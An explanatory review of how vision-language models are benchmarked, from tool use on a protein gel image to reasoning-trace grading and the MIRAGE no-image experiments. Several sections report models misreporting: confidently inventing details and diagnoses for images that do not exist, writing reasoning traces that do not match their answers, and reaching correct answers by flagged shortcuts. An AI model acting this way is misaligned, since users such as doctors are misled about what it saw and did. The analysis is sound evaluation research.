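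One of the questions is about a gel, a slab of jelly in which proteins separate into spots according to their properties. In this image, the height of a spot indicates the protein's molecular weight. The task is to find spot 22 and estimate its weight in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct range is 40–50 kDa, and three models approached it very differently:

| Model | What it did | Turns | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
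| GPT-6 Astra | Opened the image, enlarged it once and looked again | 6 | 40–50 kDa |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Cropped the area, raised the contrast and calculated the weight from pixel positions | 18 | 40–50 kDa |
| Grok 4.7 | Added grids and reference lines, and viewed 20 images | 27 | 50–70 kDa |

The spot is faint, and the printed number 22 is slightly above it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's measurements put the spot at about 48.7 kDa and the number at about 53 kDa. Grok 4.7 measured carefully, but it apparently judged the weight from the number and the arrow leading from it rather than from the spot. Across the whole test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but its score of 60% was only one point higher.

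On Humanity's Sixth Sense, tools helped more. Guo and colleagues gave four models 388 of its questions and let them work in many steps and inspect the images with code. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. Across the four models, errors from missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Errors from treating things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101; zooming in enlarges small details but doesn't show how far away they are.

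*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, a study from a research program at the company Prime Intellect, examined whether tools let models solve new questions or just make them more reliable. Yang (2026) reports the main results in *Study proposes the Visual Harness framework*. The study measured how often models answered 2,000 questions correctly on a single attempt, and what share they solved at least once in eight attempts. Without tools, larger models did better than smaller ones on single attempts but solved about the same share of questions at least once. With tools, Alibaba's Qwen models solved more questions at least once, but their accuracy on single attempts stayed the same or fell slightly because they used the tools inconsistently.

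GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, improved on both measures when it had enough computation for reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, tools raised its accuracy on single attempts from 57.1% to 63.5%, and the share of questions it solved at least once in eight attempts from 75.4% to 82.4%. Even then, it rarely solved the newly solvable questions on all eight attempts.

Tools also don't help when a model answers from prior knowledge, such as that dogs have four legs, instead of using them to check the picture. Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini image tools for the altered pictures, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

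### Are these puzzles contrived?

Dogs almost always have four legs, so a model that assumes this will seldom be wrong in practice, even if it miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog in a test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues accepted a similar point about VQA-CP, where a model loses marks for assuming that plates are white. MMVP and ZeroBench are also full of questions chosen because a model or an encoder had failed them. None of these scores estimates how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

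BlindTest partly supports this objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about a quarter of the line-crossing questions wrong, yet it scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a widely used test about charts. Most ChartQA questions evidently don't depend on seeing exactly where two lines meet.

But artificial pictures are useful for finding out why a model fails. If a model misreads a medical chart, the cause could be the curves, the terminology or the statistics. If it can't tell whether two plain lines cross, the cause can't be terminology or statistics. CLEVR's colored shapes served the same purpose.

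The expectation problem matters most in work where people look for exceptions. An inspector checking shoes for misprinted logos needs to find the one with four stripes. A system that always reports three will be right about almost every shoe but will miss that one. The gel question shows a similar mistake in real scientific material, where reading the label's position instead of the spot's changes the result.

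Models still fall well short of full marks on tests with realistic material. Humanity's Sixth Sense takes its pictures and clips from public collections such as Wikimedia Commons, and any attentive adult should be able to answer its questions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page also lists results for Chartography, a test of specialized charts that professionals use, including survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts of share prices. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 71.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 71%. Those questions also require knowledge of the field, so some of the errors may come from missing knowledge rather than poor vision.

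## 2024 to 2026: checking the reasoning behind a correct answer

Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's sales, in thousands, as 20 in 2021, 30 in 2022 and 45 in 2023. The question is "By what percentage did sales grow from 2022 to 2023?", and the options are 25%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Sales rose by 15 from 30, so the answer is 15/30, or 50%.

A model can get this right without reading the chart properly. If it compares the wrong pair of bars, 2021 and 2022, it calculates 10/20, which is also 50%. If it misreads the last bar as 60 and then divides the rise by the new figure instead of the old one, the two errors cancel out and it gets 30/60, which is 50% again. A model that can't read the bars at all will guess the right option a quarter of the time.

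All of these models get full marks. A no-image baseline might not expose the misreadings either, because those models did use the picture. Some researchers therefore grade the working as well as the answer. Others grade only the answer but ask each question in several versions, so that a faulty method is likely to fail on at least one.

### Scoring steps in MathVerse

A reasoning trace is the series of written steps a model produces before its final answer. To grade traces in MathVerse, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the key steps in a model's response, such as a length read from the diagram or the result of a calculation. They gave GPT-4 only the response, so that it would not start solving the problem itself. GPT-4V then received the steps along with the question, the diagram and the reference answer, and marked each step right or wrong. The researchers did not write a list of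 expected steps, because a problem can have several valid solutions.

The steps count for 70% of the final score:

score = 0.7 × (share of steps that are correct) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0).

The model whose two errors cancelled out might reason that sales were 30 in 2022 (right), that they were 60 in 2023 (wrong), that they rose by 30 (wrong), and that growth is the rise divided by the new figure (wrong). With one of four steps right and a correct final answer, it scores 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.475. Another model reads both bars correctly and finds the rise of 15, but gets the final division wrong and answers 40%. With three of four steps right, it scores 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the model with the wrong answer scores higher.

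The table shows average results for the five MathVerse versions that include a picture. The last column comes from solving the formula for the share of correct steps.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Score with steps | Implied share of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 39.4% | 54.4% | 61% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.3% | 37.2% | 42% |
| Gemini-Pro | 23.5% | 35.3% | 40% |
| G-LLaVA | 16.6% | 15.7% | 15% |

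Most models scored higher when their steps were graded, because many of their wrong answers followed some correct work. But in 15.3% of GPT-4V's results on the text-dominant version, a correct answer came with partly or wholly incorrect reasoning, which the average scores don't show. That figure appears to be a share of all the problems, in which case it is 28% of the problems GPT-4V got right. GPT-4V was also grading its own work, and it misread graphs of functions often enough that the researchers gave it extra written information about them.

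A step score also depends on what a model writes down. That may be why removing the diagram raised Qwen-VL-Max's score with steps even though its answer accuracy fell. A model that can't see the diagram probably writes fewer steps describing it, so it has fewer chances to get those steps wrong.

### Quality, robustness and efficiency in MME-CoT

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes written lists of the expected reasoning steps. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) The test has 1,130 questions, 837 of which require reasoning. For these 837, annotators working from GPT-4o's drafts listed 3,865 key steps, with separate lists where a problem had several solutions. GPT-4o then compared each model's trace with the lists.

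Recall is the share of key steps that appear in the trace. Precision is the share of the model's own inferences and image descriptions that are correct. The quality score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the sales question, the key steps might be the two bar heights, the rise of 15 and the answer of 50%. If a model writes "30 in 2022 and 45 in 2023, so 50%", its precision is 1 but its recall is 3/4, because it leaves out the rise. Its F1 is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86, even though everything it wrote is correct.

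Alibaba's QVQ, which checks and revises its work, had an F1 of 62.0%, compared with 55.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B, which doesn't. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored highest, ahead of GPT-4o. But between 30% and 40% of the steps in which models reconsidered their work did not help answer the question. As another measure of efficiency, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of steps that are relevant to the question. They rescale this share, r, to (r − α)/(1 − α), where α is a constant chosen to spread the models' scores further apart.

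The robustness test uses each question twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The change in accuracy is called "stability" on perception questions and "efficacy" on reasoning questions. Most models did worse on perception questions when they wrote out steps, and InternVL2.5-8B lost 6.8 points.

That finding partly reflects how the test was built. To sort question types into perception and reasoning, the researchers first checked whether step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Question types on which the prompting made no difference or lowered performance were candidates for the perception group. Experts then reviewed the questions one by one, but a group chosen this way will still tend to contain questions on which writing out steps doesn't help.

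### High marks for wrong answers

A trace can also read well but reach a wrong answer. In *MMLU-Reason*, Tie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade traces from 0 to 10 on relevance to the question, relevance to the answer and consistency of steps. On 141 questions about code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 9.56, 9.31 and 9.30, its best average across the six subjects. It answered 21.28% of those questions correctly, below the 25.53% scored by random guessing.

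These grades don't measure whether the steps are true. A model that compares the wrong bars and then calculates correctly has still written a relevant and consistent trace. The consistency grades also look generous. When Tie and colleagues sorted the flaws in Claude's traces, inconsistency was the most common, at 41.5%, although Claude's average consistency grade was at least 8.4 in every subject.

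In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) returned to reference steps and tested more recent models. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions from existing tests, including MMVP and ScienceQA. In one question, a model has to pick the smallest of three game consoles. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle console after stating that it was larger than the others.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy, 57.99%, but its responses contained only 47.9% of the reference steps. It listed 5.3 steps per question on average, while the references had 11.6, and each step could match only one reference step, so it could hardly have matched many more than half. Barrios and Jin call this mix of high accuracy and low coverage "cherry-picking" and see it as a sign that models skip intermediate reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 wrote less.

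Many of the reference steps are also unnecessary. One question asks whether the "Z" key is visible in a close-up of a keyboard. A person would look for a Z and answer no, but the reference solution has ten steps and begins by describing the other keys.

### How many correct answers have faulty reasoning?

The most detailed count from 2026 is in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues. They examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three language models voted on whether each solution used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fitted, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The judging models were not given the reference answer.

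| Model | Answer accuracy | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest answer accuracy but fell behind Kimi and Gemini when answers that judges flagged for shortcuts were not counted. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

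A solution flagged as a shortcut can still be valid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. But a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so a matching product proves that the answer is right.

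The counts are also less certain than they look. PhD-level experts labeled 300 of the solutions, and the judges missed 39% of those the experts considered shortcuts and flagged 17% of those they considered sound. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but at these error rates that is true only if more than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts. When shortcuts are rarer, false alarms outnumber misses because there are many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. The judges flagged so few easy problems that the false-alarm rate must be lower on some problems, but it is still unclear whether a particular model's figure is too low or too high.

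A prompting experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts raise scores. The researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Excluding answers that the judges flagged as shortcuts, it fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost marks had come from flagged answers.

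Other counts of correct answers with faulty reasoning are higher, but they come from special cases. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a model critic considered only 12 of 195 solutions with correct answers to be supported by the given premises. The researchers had assembled that pool from hard problems and do not extend the result beyond it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual review of olympiad problems in which OpenAI's o1 had a fully correct solution for 12.5% of its correct final answers. Olympiad graders expect a complete proof, a much higher standard than most visual tests set, and o1 dates from 2024.

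None of these studies shows how often today's leading models reach a correct answer after misreading a picture. The MathVerse figure comes closest, but it describes GPT-4V in early 2024.

### Can a model judge another model's reasoning?

Models used as judges seem to be better at sorting reasoning steps by type than at checking them against an image. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had models divide reasoning traces into steps that describe the image and steps that reason from it, then decide whether each description was accurate. Compared with human annotations of 300 examples, the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.93 for identifying descriptions but 0.69 for deciding whether they were accurate. A judge that misreads the same small detail as the model it is grading will approve the mistake.

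CRYSTAL matches steps with a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. In a sample of 100 pairs weighted toward difficult cases, a human annotator rejected 16 of the 53 matches that the program accepted. A wrong step can also closely resemble a correct one. "The middle console is larger" and "the middle console is smaller" differ by one word, but they can't both be right.

Researchers can test a judge model by planting an error in a reasoning trace while keeping the final answer correct. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) does this with misread images, invalid deductions and minor slips, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. Shi and colleagues asked models to name the type of error in a faulty trace, and found them notably worse at this than at producing solutions.

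Answer matching also makes errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 127 cases from text-only mathematics in which a model judge and a strict matching program disagreed. It estimated that the judge was wrong in about 40. In the other 87 or so, the program had failed to recognize a correct answer or had used a faulty reference. One typical mistake by the judge was to credit a response that stopped before reaching an answer, because the reasoning looked good.

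### Did the written steps produce the answer?

Even a perfect judge would grade only what the model wrote. As Uppaal and colleagues point out, features of the image and question can lead directly to an answer inside the model, and the trace may be a justification added afterwards. The model could then write a sound trace for a guess, or a flawed one for an answer it had found some other way. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes another team's benchmark that distinguishes such justifications from traces whose steps look coherent but have no causal link to the answer. Models can even write fluent traces about images they never received.

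*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested the connection by starting models' traces with a false statement about the image. The models rarely objected to the statement and often reasoned from it, even while directing attention to the object in question. This suggests that written steps influence what follows. But the answer in the trace differed from the final answer in 12.0% of the traces analyzed for MiMo-VL-7B and 8.1% of those for InternVL3.5-8B. So a trace is evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not a reliable record of it.

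### Asking the same question in different versions

Researchers can avoid interpreting traces by changing the question. Suppose the sales chart now shows 20, 30 and 36. The correct answer becomes 6/30, or 20%, but the model that compares the first two bars still answers 50%, so researchers can detect its mistake from the answer alone.

*DynaMath* (2024) automates this for mathematics. Each of its 501 problems is a short program that can change the numbers, graphs or shapes, draw the new picture and work out the new answer. The researchers generated ten versions of each problem. Average-case accuracy is the share of all 5,010 versions a model answers correctly, while worst-case accuracy is the share of the 501 problems for which it gets all ten versions right. The best models in the original tests averaged about 65%, but their worst-case accuracy was only about 35%.

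A low worst-case score does not show that a model isn't reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each version correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four versions right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

For ten versions, it is about 11%. A student who understands percentages but makes a slip in every fifth calculation would do equally badly.

Comparing the two scores is more informative. If a model averaged 65% and its errors were independent, it would get all ten versions right for only 1.3% of the problems. The actual figure was about 35%, so errors were concentrated in certain problems. On the remaining problems, the models averaged about 46%. Some of those failures may be due to chance or to versions with more awkward numbers. Models give inconsistent answers even when nothing changes, as GPT-6 Astra did when Artificial Analysis showed it the same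 scientific images three times.

*NaturalBench* (2024) does something similar with photographs. Each group has two images and two questions, chosen so that changing only the image or only the question changes the answer. A program that always answers "yes" gets two of the four image-question combinations right, and so does one that answers each question without looking at the image. This extends the pairs in VQA v2 and MMVP, which used one question for two images.

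People got all four answers right in more than 90% of the groups, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored 50 to 70 points lower. By the arithmetic above, a model that scores 40% on whole groups could be right about 80% of the time on single questions. That would be well above what a model could achieve without the images, but well below human accuracy. Like MMVP, the test uses images that CLIP had confused, so it doesn't estimate how often models misread ordinary photographs.

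*We-Math* (2024) splits longer problems into their component steps and asks each step as a separate question. It has about 6,500 problems covering 67 mathematical concepts. The method resembles GQA's consistency measure, which checks answers that follow from each other. A model that solves every step but fails the full problem has trouble combining what it knows. The strict scoring rule applies the label "rote memorization" when a model solves the full problem but fails on a step.

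A model can get a whole problem right and one of its parts wrong without having memorized anything, so the label assumes too much. If a problem has two parts, and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each part and the whole right, it will get the whole right and at least one part wrong 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 29% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-4o showed little of this pattern, while many other models still showed it. Those models may have memorized some problems, but unreliable models would produce the same pattern.

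### The case for counting correct answers

These difficulties explain why most benchmarks still report answer accuracy. A program can compare thousands of answers almost for free, and anyone who runs it on the same responses will get the same score. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj observe that evaluation tends to become more expensive and less reliable as it moves from fixed answers to judgments. A score assigned by GPT-4o can also change when OpenAI updates or withdraws the model.

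Scoring only the final answer also gives a model no credit for writing more steps, using the expected method or sounding like the judge. This matters beyond the test because developers train models on whatever they can score. When Barrios and Jin rewarded a small InternVL model for matching reference steps as well as for correct answers, it went from writing 3.75 steps per question to 9.49. Its accuracy rose from 37.61% to 45.76%, but its steps were more often out of order.

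The chance that errors cancel out also depends on the question. It is fairly high when there are four options and the numbers are round, as on the sales chart. If there are no options and the answer is 17.3%, a model that misreads a bar will seldom get it right. Test designers can therefore make a correct answer stronger evidence of sound reasoning by removing the options, choosing numbers for which common mistakes give different results, and asking several versions of each question. These changes keep the scoring automatic, but they can't show where a model went wrong, which is the main reason to read the steps.

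## 2026: frontier models tested with the images removed

In *MIRAGE* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models without telling them that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. One of the benchmarks was MMMU-Pro, whose creators had already used text-only models to filter out questions that needed no image.

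*MIRAGE* gives good evidence that models can answer many benchmark questions without the images, though weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest. Results like these can also seem to show that models ignore images they do have, or that models can't see. Testing those claims requires experiments in which the models have an image, and other researchers ran several in 2026.

### The mirage score

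The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Google's Gemini Pro, 2.5 and 3. Besides MMMU-Pro, the benchmarks were two tests about videos (Video-MME and Video-MMMU), VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about medical scans), MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (difficult medical questions). The prompts were the same with and without the images, including the instruction to answer based on them. Asadi and colleagues call the runs without images "mirage mode", and define

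mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images and scored 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 63%. Averaged over the four models, the benchmarks' mirage scores ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, with four options per question, the usual correction subtracts 0.25 from both accuracies, which lowers the score from 0.63 to (0.479 − 0.25)/(0.760 − 0.25) = 0.45.

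This weakens one of the study's main findings, that for every model and benchmark the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. GPT-5.1's 47.9% is indeed greater than the 28.1 points it gained from the images, but random guessing would produce 25 of those 47.9 points. (The paper's own counts also conflict with the finding. They give Gemini 3 Pro 335 correct answers out of 1,042 on MicroVQA without images, or 32.1%, and it scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro may be in the wrong order, since swapping them removes the conflict. In either order, both models' corrected mirage scores on MMMU-Pro are below one half.)

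The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues found that naming MicroVQA raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. They suspect that models have learned the typical patterns of these datasets from public training questions and leaked test questions.

Mirage scores are much lower on some tests. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with the images and 20.4% without them, and GPT-5 Mini scored 21.3% and 9.8%. Their mirage scores are therefore about 45% and 46%, even before any correction for guessing.

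### Phantom-0 and descriptions of absent images

Asadi and colleagues also wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. One is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

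Every model tested had an average mirage rate above 60%. Most reached 90 to 100% when the prompt included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When the researchers asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

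Gemini 3 Pro also gave diagnoses based on nonexistent medical images, 200 for each of five kinds of image. It reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the common answers. The prompt encouraged this by stating that there was one attachment and asking for a "final diagnosis". But software could easily send a similar prompt after an image fails to upload, and a doctor reading the response would have no sign that the image was missing.

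How often a model detects that an image is missing depends on the model and on how it is used. Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through developer interfaces. Telling the apps that there was an attachment largely removed this advantage. In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test about flaws in AI-generated pictures, researchers removed the images and added "no image was provided" as an answer option. GPT-5.4 chose it every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time.

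Phantom-0 shows that models often fail to notice when an image is missing. A model that makes up a license plate number when it has no photograph may still read the plate correctly when it has one.

### Lower scores when told to guess

Researchers measuring a no-image baseline often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with mirage mode for GPT-5.1. The model scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

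GPT-5.1 had the same question and options both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the text, while a model that behaves as if it has an image also uses subtler patterns in the benchmark.

That is possible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. The extra instruction also asked the model to explain its answer, and it may have made the model more cautious or changed how long it reasoned. Small changes in the prompt can greatly affect these baselines. Adding two solved examples, for instance, doubled Qwen1.5-72B's score on MMMU without images. Whatever the cause, a baseline from a model that has been told to guess may underestimate how well it can do without the image.

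### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The study's most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never received, and the researchers could not tell some of these explanations from the reference ones.

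The model was released before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. But the 100,000 training questions came from the same source as the test, so the model could learn from them which answers tend to go with which wording, as question-only models did on VQA in 2015. The radiologists presumably hadn't studied thousands of answered ReXVQA questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at medicine.

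The result shows that a model can get a very high score on ReXVQA from the text alone, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, especially if that model trained on the public questions. The result doesn't show that the frontier models got their own scores this way.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean to repair existing benchmarks. They run, without images, all the models they want to compare, delete every question that any of them answered correctly, and test all the models with images on the rest. An optional step, which they skipped, is to train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any remaining questions that it can answer.

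The method, applied with all the models except Claude Opus 4.5, removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks, including 1,302 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730.

B-Clean would delete many of these questions because of lucky guesses alone. Suppose every question in a four-option test needs its image, and three models guess at random and independently. All three would get a question wrong with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would delete the other 58%. With five options it would delete 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, and with ten options 1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

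The number of options therefore matters a great deal. MMMU-Pro has a version with up to ten options, but according to the paper, the version tested has four. The other two benchmarks have five.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left after B-Clean | Removed | Expected from random guessing | Estimated share that a model could really answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 41% |
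| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% | 50% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 48.8% | 55% |

I calculated the last column by assuming that at least one model could answer some of the questions from the text, and that all three guessed independently on the rest. On MMMU-Pro, 24.7% of the questions remain. If these are the 42.2% of unanswerable questions that all three models guessed wrong, the unanswerable questions make up 0.247/0.422 = 59% of the test, which leaves 41% that a model could answer.

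The models probably don't guess independently, because they learned from similar text and may prefer the same options. Lucky guesses then remove fewer questions, so a larger share of the removals must come from real clues. If all three models always made the same guess, luck would remove only 25% of the unanswerable questions, and the estimate for MMMU-Pro would rise to 67%. Even the lower estimate, which assumes independent guesses, is high for a benchmark built to require images, but it is well below the 75.3% of questions removed.

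The problem gets worse as researchers compare more models. Ten models guessing independently would eliminate 94% of a four-option test, even if every question needed its image. Yuan and colleagues used a safer rule, removing a multiple-choice question only if five models averaged above 50% accuracy on it without the image. If each model guesses once per question, this rule removes about 10% of four-option questions by chance.

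B-Clean can also leave in questions that a model outside the comparison could answer without the image. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the same problem in text-only legal questions. Researchers had filtered the questions until one model could not pick out the answers from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still recovered 51.5% of the answers.

### The scores after cleaning

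| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

When a score drops after questions are deleted, the size of the drop does not show how much of the original score came from ignoring the images, because the models may also have been able to answer those questions from the images.

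The scores on the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions are more informative, because none of the three models had answered any of them correctly without the image. A model that ignored the images would either repeat its wrong answers and score 0%, or guess again and score about 25%. With the images, all three scored above 67%, which is strong evidence that they used them.

On MicroVQA, by contrast, the models scored about as well as random guessing, which would get 20%. GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, or 15.4%. A model can score below chance because B-Clean removes questions where the model's preferred answer was right and keeps those where it was wrong. The models may be poor at interpreting microscope images, but some of the remaining questions may also have wrong or disputable reference answers, because a filter like this tends to keep such questions.

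Asadi and colleagues note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and ten apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning, so the evidence that cleaning changes which model is best is weak.

Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro barely changed after the deletions. The figures imply that it answered about 884 of the 1,302 deleted questions correctly with the images, only 26 more than without them. On the remaining 428 questions, it answered about 292 correctly with the images and none without them. This may be because the scores for the full benchmark come from the harder ten-option and vision-only versions, while the other scores come from the four-option version. If so, the mirage scores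 for MMMU-Pro are too high and the drops after cleaning are too small.

### Do models ignore the images they have?

Researchers can check whether a model uses an image by changing the image and keeping the question the same. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models this way on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. The models scored between 94% and 98% with the full photographs and between 50% and 57% without any image. Guessing would score 50%, so the models clearly weren't relying on the text alone when they had the photographs.

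But the models often needed only a rough view of the scene. With three quarters of each photograph blacked out, they still scored between 76% and 81%. Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object's pixels in photographs that contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was there 90% of the time, down from 96%. The black shape could have revealed what the object was, so the researchers also used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. A model can reasonably infer a glove from the rest of a baseball scene, for instance, even when no glove is visible.

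Lan and colleagues measured log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. Hiding or replacing the object reduced this difference, but often not enough to change the answer to "no". Accuracy alone would not show this partial use of the evidence.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), tested five vision-language models by swapping whole images. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the correct answer is yes. The answer should stay the same when the researchers swap in an X-ray from another patient with fluid there, and change when they swap in one from a patient without it.

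| Model | Correct answers changed when the finding stayed the same | Correct answers changed when the finding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so it ignored the images. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its answers did not reflect what the X-rays showed. The other three models used the images, but when the correct answer changed, they repeated their original answer in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

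Ordinary accuracy could hide these differences. A text-only medical model scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a group of 452 questions whose answer was always yes.

Newer models have similar trouble when something expected is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. On average, the models correctly reported that the part was not visible only 50.6% of the time. On the unedited pictures, every model was right at least 94% of the time. The models therefore responded to about half the edits, which a model that ignored the image could not do.

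### What happens inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the problem in two open models' internal activity. They labeled a response to an image "mirage-like" if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activity while it had the image.

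Simple probes were right 72 to 75% of the time on radiology questions from VQA-RAD, using one common way of reading the model's internal activity. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses reached about 59 to 62%, so the probes probably detected something beyond the wording. Probes that also used the model's activity when it ran without the image reached about 96 to 97%, but that result is less impressive because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image.

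Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. In one, the model answers from the text without using any visual information. In the other, it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. To see how much the text helps, they compared the probability a model gave the correct answer after reading the question with the probability it gave after reading only "What is the answer?" They call the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities the Prior Harnessing Index. For one model, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The questions thus made the correct answer much more likely on MMMU-Pro but slightly less likely on VQA-RAD, where the researchers think imagined pictures play a larger part.

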